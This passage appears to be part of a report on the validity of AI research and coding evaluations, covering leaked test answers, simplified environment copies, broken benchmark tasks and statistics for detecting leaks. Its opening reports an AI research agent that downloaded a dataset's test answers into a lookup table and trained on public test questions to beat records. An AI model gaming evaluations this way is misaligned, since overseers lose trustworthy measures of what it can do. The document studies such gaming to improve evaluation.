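On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the published record was 0.78. On a language-understanding task, it trained on a public file containing the test questions. On a programming task, it used a downloaded model that had probably trained on the benchmark or on very similar problems. This kind of leak can happen even if the agent's own model has never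 seen the problems.

The other two cases are less clear. The agent used models that others had already trained to judge how sentences relate to each other, which was almost the task it had been given. A sensible researcher would also choose a suitable existing model, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues flagged these results because the agent's success came mostly from the earlier training rather than from a new method.

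Excluding all five results, AIRA2 beat the published record on six tasks instead of 11, or 30% of the benchmark instead of 55%. Including the two doubtful cases raises the total to eight. Five of the six clean results were on tasks that involved predicting molecular properties or forecasting ride demand, where the agent trained its models from scratch. It improved the records on those tasks by 8% to 29%, mostly by combining known techniques well.

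The audit suggests that evaluators should consider what could leak as well as how open-ended the task is. An agent that finds a published method still has to make it work, but one that finds the test labels can get a perfect score without doing any research. AIRA2 normally keeps the labels used for scoring away from the agent, but that didn't help when the same labels could be downloaded. Evaluators could prevent this by collecting new labels for a known problem, without having to invent a new research question.

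### Whether using public answers is fair

Some people think agents should be free to use everything available. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a pragmatic case for letting agents start from the winning solutions and technical blog posts and try to improve on them. Human researchers work this way. An agent that ignored the literature would waste time rediscovering old results, and a test that rewarded this would be a poor measure of its usefulness in a laboratory.

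The argument is strongest when the agent has to beat the best known result, because copying that result then earns no credit. It is weaker when the agent is competing with people who didn't have the same information. Entrants in a past Kaggle competition, for example, couldn't read the winning solution before submitting their own, so an agent that remembers it has an advantage they lacked. Copying test labels can't be defended as building on earlier research, because labels don't help anyone solve the next problem.

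As with training on a company's own code, what counts as fair depends on how the score will be used. A manager should give an agent credit for finding and installing a published speed-up, but a forecaster who wants to know whether agents can find unpublished ones should not. Jain similarly argues that some coding tests should allow web access because using the web is part of the job. Evaluators can give both the manager and the forecaster what they need by running the agent with and without access and publishing both scores, as Cursor did.

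Doing this for research tasks would also fill a gap in the evidence. Cursor's reruns directly estimate how much run-time leaks add to current coding scores, but no equally good estimate exists for research. MLE-bench's checks used models from 2024, ResearchGym tested hints on one model from 2025, and the AIRS-Bench audit identified suspicious results but did not rerun those tasks under stricter conditions. AIRA2 ran each task three times, using eight GPUs for about 72 hours per run, so repeating all 20 tasks would take roughly 35,000 GPU-hours. Repeating only the five flagged tasks, with the original datasets blocked, would take about 8,600.

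## How much a copy differs from the original environment

If a copy preserves nearly everything that affects an agent's score, outsiders can use it instead of asking a company for access. The best test would be to give one agent the same jobs in the original and the copy, then compare its success rates. None of the projects described so far did this for AI research. Researchers have instead measured some of what a copy loses separately, mostly in software engineering.

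The table lists seven things a copy can lose. A score from the copy is too high if the agent would do worse at the same job in the original environment.

| What the copy loses | Likely error in the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge | Too low | The agent has to rediscover what employees could have told it |
| Irrelevant and outdated files | Too high | The agent doesn't have to find the right ones |
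| Unclear goals | Too high | The task's author has already decided what counts as success |
| Colleagues to ask | Either | The agent can't ask questions, but it doesn't have to coordinate with anyone |
| Standards of acceptable work | Too high | Automatic tests check less than a colleague would |
| Long duration | Too high | Early mistakes have less time to cause trouble |
| Large-scale computing | Either | The agent avoids faults that occur only on big clusters, but can't show that an idea works at scale |

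These errors can cancel out. An agent might lose ten points because nobody told it about the erratic rack of machines, and gain ten because someone deleted the outdated drafts. The copy would then give the right score for that agent, but probably the wrong one for an agent that copes better with outdated drafts.

### What an outsider doesn't know

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested how much familiarity with a project matters. They took five recent problems from one of METR's internal repositories and split one that described two separate jobs, making six jobs in total. The models had not seen the solutions in training. METR's maintainers, the people responsible for the code, had fixed the problems as part of their normal work. Outside contractors then attempted four of the jobs, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted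 all six at least five times each.

The maintainers graded the results as they would review a colleague's work. A change got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite and 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) without edits.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | Best model's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 0.88 |
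| Change a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second half of the split problem | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' results were more consistent with the contractors' times. The comments took a maintainer about five minutes, but no model completed that job in about 30 attempts. On METR's benchmarks, these models usually succeeded at five-minute tasks. Their failure is much less surprising if the job counts as 93 minutes of work.

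Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools and techniques, whereas the models knew those but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. Adding a manual for each tool to a copied environment would therefore help a human newcomer more than an agent.

The range of 5 to 18 comes from only four jobs, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version. Treating the delay as a multiple may also be misleading, because the contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on each job, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project, which would hardly matter on a job lasting a week. But longer jobs probably require more background knowledge, and these four were too short to show how the delay grows. In the forum discussion *interpreting the metr time horizons post*, one participant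 suggests that forecasters should arguably discount the delay.

The delay also affects the human times that evaluators compare agents against. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) emphasizes that a time horizon measures ability relative to a particular set of tasks. METR timed skilled outsiders on tasks designed to need little background. Company jobs usually need more. If the contractors' ratios held, an agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore manage only jobs that an employee finishes in 3 to 11 minutes.

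Suppose a researcher diagnosed the March slowdown in two hours because she already distrusted the rack involved, while a hired expert would have needed two days. An evaluator comparing an agent with a person who has the same information should use the expert's time, but a manager deciding whether to delegate the job needs the researcher's time. Publishing only the expert's time would make a successful agent look more useful to the company than it is.

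### Clutter, vague goals and absent colleagues

The extra files in PharmaCo lowered agents' performance by 8.7 percentage points, according to Hua and Lian. Kwa and colleagues measured messiness more broadly by checking METR's longer tasks for 16 features, such as whether a task came from real life, whether a mistake could be irreversible and whether the environment changed by itself. Each feature added one point to a messiness score. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

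After accounting for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that trend continued from 3 points to 12, the success rate would fall by more than 70 percentage points, so we can't learn much about real research from it. The team also chose features they expected to make tasks harder for current models, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would with a neutral list.

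None of these tasks involved other people or agents. A participant in the forum discussion compares such work to what a programming savant who could barely interact with colleagues could do. Evaluators can add simulated colleagues, as in TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark that Hua and Lian cite. But a simulated engineer can tell the agent about the rack only if the evaluator knew to include that information.

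### Work that passes its tests but isn't good enough

In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

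All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. METR estimated that a person could fix them in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original jobs had taken. The 38% success rate therefore overstates how much of the agent's work was ready to use, though a rate of zero would leave out the useful work it had done.

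METR notes that both projects are mature and have very strict standards, and that agents may do better elsewhere. The loss in a research environment would probably depend on the task. A researcher may not care about documentation in a trial script she plans to delete, but she will care about it in the pipeline her whole team uses.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 had written the changes for SWE-bench Verified, and most of the changes had passed its automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed each change in a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the original problem. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

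The reviewers also saw 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

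With only 47 human changes, sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted rate in the example falls from 62% to 42%, so "half" is approximate. The reviewers were asked to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models had one attempt each, while programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards.

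Merge rates from everyday use show smaller gaps. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes on GitHub to code that sets up computing infrastructure. Projects merged 78.9% of human changes and 87.4% of agent changes that were not disclosed as an agent's work. Within the same project, however, maintainers merged undisclosed agent changes 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones, and disclosed agent changes 10.4 points less often. People probably discard or repair much of an agent's poor work before submitting it, and a copy without those people would omit that step.

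Knowing that an AI wrote a change may affect whether reviewers accept it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation once it had passed automatic checks. For reorganized code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. An evaluator who asks people to grade agents' work should therefore hide who wrote it, as METR tried to do.

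A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agents' attempts to make software faster, which is close to the pipeline job. It reports that 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain on their main workload or made it slower. An evaluator grading a pipeline speed-up should time the new code and ask someone who knows the pipeline whether the team would keep it.

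### What researchers thought the tests missed

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D*, before most of the research benchmarks in this area existed. He showed them two tests under development. In one, an agent had to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version, then retrain and evaluate the model. In the other, it had to fix a timing bug in code for graphics processors. Six of the eight thought an agent that could do one or both kinds of work would speed up AI research substantially. The other two said their work depended on harder, less clearly defined problems.

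The researchers also named kinds of work that they wanted tests to cover or considered especially important. Later tests have covered some of them.

| Kind of work | Later coverage |
|---|---|
| Improving a system by any method | RE-Bench, ResearchGym and InnovationEval, all on a small scale |
| Finding a bug that gives wrong results but no error message | OpenAI's questions about past bottlenecks may include such bugs, but outsiders can't see them |
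| Using small experiments to predict large ones | One RE-Bench task |
| Creating and improving datasets | Little direct coverage, although it can form part of a wider task |
| Monitoring training runs | OpenAI's records of live work |
| Organizing training on large clusters | OpenAI's records of launching runs, but none of the public tests described so far |
| Communicating and setting priorities | Simulated colleagues in office benchmarks, but hardly anything for AI research |

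In the RE-Bench task, an agent has to predict the best size and training time for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations, but each of its own experiments may use no more than 10¹⁶. It therefore has to extrapolate by a factor of at least 50, which is a real research skill. Both figures are tiny compared with the number of calculations in a leading company's training run.

One of Owen's participants said that some training methods work only on large models. On a small stand-in cluster, an agent might reject such a method because it showed no benefit, and the evaluator would wrongly mark the agent down. Another participant said that much of their work was dealing with large-cluster problems that rarely appear in research papers. Copying the logs of past failures would let an agent practise diagnosis, but would not show whether its repair would have kept the run going.

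Short tests can also miss problems that arise in long projects. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten stages right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the project only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Agents often can recover, so the real figure may be higher, but a test of one stage wouldn't show how much higher. A two-hour task would probably have missed the poor long-term choices that agents made in the six-day shadow evaluations.

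### Why a simpler copy may be enough

Simplifying an environment can make a failure easier to explain. An agent that fails in a complete copy may have missed a file, misunderstood the request or lacked the necessary skill. If the evaluator supplies the right files and a clear goal, the first two explanations become much less likely.

A simpler copy also makes each attempt cheaper to run. If an agent succeeds half the time, ten attempts give an estimate of its success rate with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, while 100 attempts reduce the margin to about 10. An evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from 100 attempts at a simplified job than from ten at a realistic one, especially when comparing two models whose success rates differ by only 15 points.

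The copy's errors may not matter if they are the same for every model. If removing clutter adds ten points to every score, the ranking and the gaps between models stay the same. A steady error can also have a limited effect on forecasts. Suppose outsiders take *k* times as long as employees, and the time horizon doubles every *D* months. Switching from outsiders' time to employees' time then delays the date at which agents reach a given horizon by

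*D* × log₂ *k* months.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a factor of 5 would delay the date by about 16 months and a factor of 18 by about 28 months. A faster trend would shorten both delays. The team also found that on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks, although scores were lower on the messier ones.

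### When models lose different amounts

Clutter affects some agents much more than others. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer interfaces. Two of them both scored 40.0% under clean conditions, but their scores diverged sharply once the designers added disturbances to the interface.

The scaffold can cause such differences even when the model is the same. In *DuMateBench* (2026), five agents all used Claude Opus 4.8 while the designers added outdated versions, duplicates and conflicting values to their workspaces. At the highest level of clutter, the agent DuMate lost only 1.67 percentage points. The other four also differed considerably from one another, with losses from 9.49 to 20.08 points. DuMate shares the benchmark's name, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on its lead.

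Artificial clutter may also be harder for an agent to handle than real clutter, because it has no history to trace. Adding too much of it could make scores too low and favour agents that are good at spotting planted errors.

Tidying can even lead an evaluator to choose the wrong setup. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that reasoning models did better on clean material when they had tools such as search and a calculator. When the material included distractions, the models did worse with the tools than without them, partly because they kept searching and collected more irrelevant text.

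Standards of acceptable work also affect some models more than others. METR found that GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 39 minutes under automatic tests, compared with 35 for Claude Opus 4. Under the maintainers' review, GPT-5's horizon was 2 minutes and Claude Opus 4's was 4. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths, so the reversal may be chance. Even so, it is a good reason not to choose between two closely matched models on test results alone.

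An error that grows over time would be worse for forecasters than a constant one. Developers can train models against automatic tests, so models may improve faster at passing tests than at producing work that a team would accept. The evidence for a growing gap is weak, however. METR estimated that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

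Evaluators could check whether the copy distorts some models' scores more than others by running several models on a few dozen jobs in both the original environment and the copy. If every model's score changed by about the same amount, they could use the copy for routine comparisons and repeat the check when a very different model or scaffold came out. Outsiders would need a company's help for these checks, but they wouldn't need access to the original environment for every test.

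## Whether results from hidden tasks can be trusted

A hidden test can give wrong scores even if nothing has leaked, because its tasks may be faulty. Suppose an evaluator copies a company's training pipeline and, in the answer key, lists an erratic rack of machines as the cause of a slowdown in March. If the real cause was a software update, an agent that finds it will be marked wrong. Someone would probably notice the error in a public test and complain, but only the evaluator and the company can see the answer key to a hidden one.

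### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It now estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter analyzed each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. Codex-based agents examined each task inside its repository, ran tests and studied why models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and formed a view before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

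OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions don't mention, so they reject many correct solutions.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

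Low coverage raises scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are less likely to expose a task that lets bad solutions through, and nobody in the audit reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag.

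*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by an outsider, had reported problems much earlier, the day after OpenAI's recommendation. It describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, in which lenient tests were a very common problem. One task had the opposite problem. The original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests preserved the bug, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail. A reader of the post later audited the whole public set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. He reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

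The audits disagree about how many tasks are faulty, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer because developers use the benchmark to compare its models with rivals'. But the tasks are public, so a sceptic can examine the disputed ones and judge whether they are faulty.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to both of OpenAI's reviews, roughly a quarter of the tasks had a main fault other than low coverage. If those faults blocked every correct solution, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most about 76%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 to 36 of these faulty tasks. It may have remembered or looked up the published fixes, or guessed what the tests required, and some of the faults may not have blocked correct solutions. These passes can't explain a 57-point rise, but they make the last few points hard to interpret.

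### Who could find such faults in a closed set

Scale AI built the benchmark's 276 commercial tasks from startups' code in much the same way as the public ones. If the same share are broken, that would be about 83 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers needed each task's instructions, tests, repository and original fix, and only Scale AI can supply all of these for the commercial set. The forum poster could not have started checking those tasks. A model's developer might notice strange failures in its own logs, but it couldn't see the test that caused them.

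Faults in private tasks can also be mistaken for contamination of the public ones. Suppose a model solves 60% of sound tasks and 10% of faulty ones. If 30% of the public tasks are faulty, it scores 45% on the public set. If half of the private tasks are faulty, it scores 35% on the private set. Outsiders might blame the ten-point gap on contamination, even though the model had seen none of the answers.

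FrontierMath shows how long mistakes can survive in a mostly private test. The test, run by Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems written by experts, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI published only 12 of the original 350 problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but a second review of a random subsample found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. It fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024, so many of the errors had probably been there for 19 months.

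Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, but their rankings changed little. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that running every available model repeatedly would solve fewer than 70% of the problems. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Models had improved a great deal by then, but errors in the answer keys had probably also lowered the 2025 estimate.

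The owner of hidden tasks can evidently find faults in them without outside help, and AI reviewers make this much easier than it was in 2024. But the owner has to be willing to look. Epoch published its correction, while a less scrupulous owner could leave the errors in or remove the problems that embarrassed it without saying so.

Publishing a task doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it carefully either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a nonsensical formula in the first public sample problem. The error took five minutes to find, in a problem that had been online for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was wrong, though he thought models had mostly understood what he meant. Many programmers are able to check a coding task, and they have a reason to, because companies advertise their scores on such tasks. Far fewer people can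 check a problem in research mathematics, and the same is probably true of a task from an AI company's pipeline.

### When a competitor holds the secret

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rivals scored around 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which the first four versions had not mentioned. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the connection. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed rules against emailing them, but many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work.

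Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. An independent auditor would therefore need OpenAI's consent to see the problems, even though the benchmark ranks OpenAI's own models.

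Epoch apologized for the lack of disclosure and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Several commenters on the post wanted the agreement in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that developers often don't notice when they train on test data.

Others thought a ban on training missed most of the problem. A company with the problems and answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep only the changes that raise the score. This tunes its models to the test without ever training on the problems. A rival that gets one score after releasing a model can't do this.

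None of this shows that OpenAI's result was false. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch was still preparing those problems in January 2025, after the score had been widely reported.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists other reasons why its results might differ from OpenAI's, including a stronger scaffold, more computing power and a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). These could explain the gap without any cheating, but outsiders could not tell which of them did.

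### How many private tasks would reveal a leak

One check is to compare a model's score on public tasks with its score on private ones. Suppose it solves 55 of 100 public tasks (55%) and 8 of 20 private ones (40%). The gap of 15 percentage points could be due to a leak, but with only 20 private tasks, it could also be due to chance.

With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent tasks, the formulas in Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) give the standard error of the difference as

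√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

The standard error of the 15-point gap between 55% on 100 tasks and 40% on 20 tasks is √(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/20), or about 12 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −9 to 39 points. If the model were equally good at both kinds of task, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in five.

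The table shows roughly how many tasks an evaluator would need, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. "Detecting" a gap means having an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real.

| Purpose | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Make an observed 15-point gap just significant | 100 | 71 |
| Detect a real 15-point gap | 100 | 600 |
| Detect a real 15-point gap | 170 | 170 |
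| Detect a real 15-point gap | 731 | 95 |
| Detect a real 5-point gap (55% against 50%) | 1,560 | 1,560 |

Seventy-one private tasks are too few for a reliable check, because a real 15-point gap between public and private scores would reach significance only about half the time. With 100 public tasks, a reliable check would need 600 private ones, because the public score alone has a standard error of 5 points and the standard error of the gap can be at most 5.4. With a larger public set, 95 private tasks are enough.

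Research benchmarks have far fewer tasks than this. PharmaCo has eight and ResearchGym has five. Many of the measured leaks also raised scores by only a few points, which is usually too little to detect even with a few hundred private tasks.

Running each of the 20 private tasks five times gives less information than running 100 different tasks once. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the extra runs add nothing, and the standard error of the private score stays at 11 points. Treating all 100 runs as independent would give 4.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. These can be more than three times as large as naive standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them. Tasks from the same repository cause a similar problem, because a model that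 can't install the project fails all of them.

The usual formula is also unreliable for small sets. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. With 20 questions and a perfect score, the formula gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 8 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval is about 22% to 61%.

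Epoch AI has made this kind of comparison for two OpenAI models. By 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
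| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences significant. By the formula above, GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap on Tier 4 is 2.2 standard errors, which would count as significant. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which would not.

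The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that there was no leak. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the data fit both no leak and a large one. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide any help the model got on the others. All these scores predate the June correction, and if one group of problems had more errors than the other, that would distort the comparison further.

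Epoch could learn more by running a rival's model, such as Claude, on the same two groups of problems. If Claude also scored 30 points higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems, those problems are probably easier. If only OpenAI's models did unusually well on the problems OpenAI had seen, a leak or tuning would be much more likely. Both models would face identical problems, so some of the luck in choosing the problems would cancel out.

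### What the remedies cost

Independent auditors could read the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and a random sample would be enough. If an auditor drew 50 tasks at random and found 15 broken, the true share would probably lie between 19% and 44%, which is precise enough to show that the benchmark has a serious problem. The main expense is people's time. OpenAI's engineers made 1,430 individual reviews to cover 286 coding tasks, and judging whether a research task is fair may take a specialist days. Each auditor is also another person who could leak the tasks. An AI auditor would be cheaper, but its developer receives the tasks unless it runs on the evaluator's own machines or in an enclave.

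A shared fund could pay for auditors, as it could for embedded evaluators. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes adding money from governments and donors, keeping companies off the auditors' boards, and ensuring that no auditor depends on a single funder. These measures would have helped with FrontierMath only if the contract had given the auditor access.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends that benchmark owners keep questions and answers private but publish what the test is meant to measure, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. Its model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing this kind of information would expose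 a badly designed benchmark with little risk of leaking its tasks, but it wouldn't expose errors in individual tasks, such as a wrong formula. The comparison is also limited because the College Board can validate its questions against millions of test-takers' results, while a research benchmark may have results from only a dozen models.

Publishing a sample lets outsiders inspect actual tasks, but those tasks can then no longer be used as hidden ones. Even a small sample can be informative. If 42% of problems contain errors, the chance that 12 drawn at random are all sound is about 0.1%, so a careful check of a dozen random FrontierMath problems would almost certainly have found errors, probably several. The sample has to be random because an owner who picks the examples will tend to pick good ones. The owner may also have to pay people to read them, given how long the error in the first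 sample problem went unreported.

Publishing tasks after they are retired would eventually let anyone inspect them. Glazer suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them. The problems would only have to stay secret briefly, and readers could see what the models had solved. But corrections would come after people had used the scores, and constantly replacing the problems would make it harder to compare results over time, as it does for SWE-rebench. Research tasks cost too much to replace every month, so it would be better to publish them after several years of use, on a date fixed in advance so that the owner can't postpone it indefinitely. Contracts can also prevent publication. Epoch, for example, can't publish problems that OpenAI owns without OpenAI's permission.

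If a funder insists on seeing the tasks, the evaluator can keep a reserve that the funder never sees. The main drawback is that a useful reserve needs dozens or hundreds of tasks, as the table of sample sizes shows. The evaluator should write all the tasks first and then choose the reserve at random, so that the two groups differ in difficulty only by chance. It should also finish the reserve before the funder announces any results. OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions for the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, which is weaker protection because a company can pay mathematicians to solve them.

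Even an unseen task may have a public answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently with help from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. The preprint let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch learned this by examining the solution, so someone with access has to read the successful answers as well as the failed ones.

Recording the exact test configuration is the easiest remedy, and it helps explain score differences that would otherwise look like evidence of cheating. In an Epoch analysis reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Server failures can also lower scores. When Epoch ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems hit errors that generally counted as wrong answers,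 and the model scored 2%. Epoch disclosed the errors, but a reader who saw only the score would not have known about them.

Companies may resist publishing their full setup because a good scaffold is a competitive advantage. In that case, the evaluator can run the model in both the company's setup and a standard one, and report both scores. Different results don't imply dishonesty. Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA, a public benchmark, closely matched its own. This is encouraging, but developers may take more care with a test that anyone can rerun.

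Evaluators should also keep every answer. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. Because Epoch had saved the models' answers, it could regrade them and credit five model configurations without rerunning anything. For another problem, the question itself was wrong, and Epoch had to rerun every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Rerunning models on a research task as long as a shadow evaluation would be expensive.
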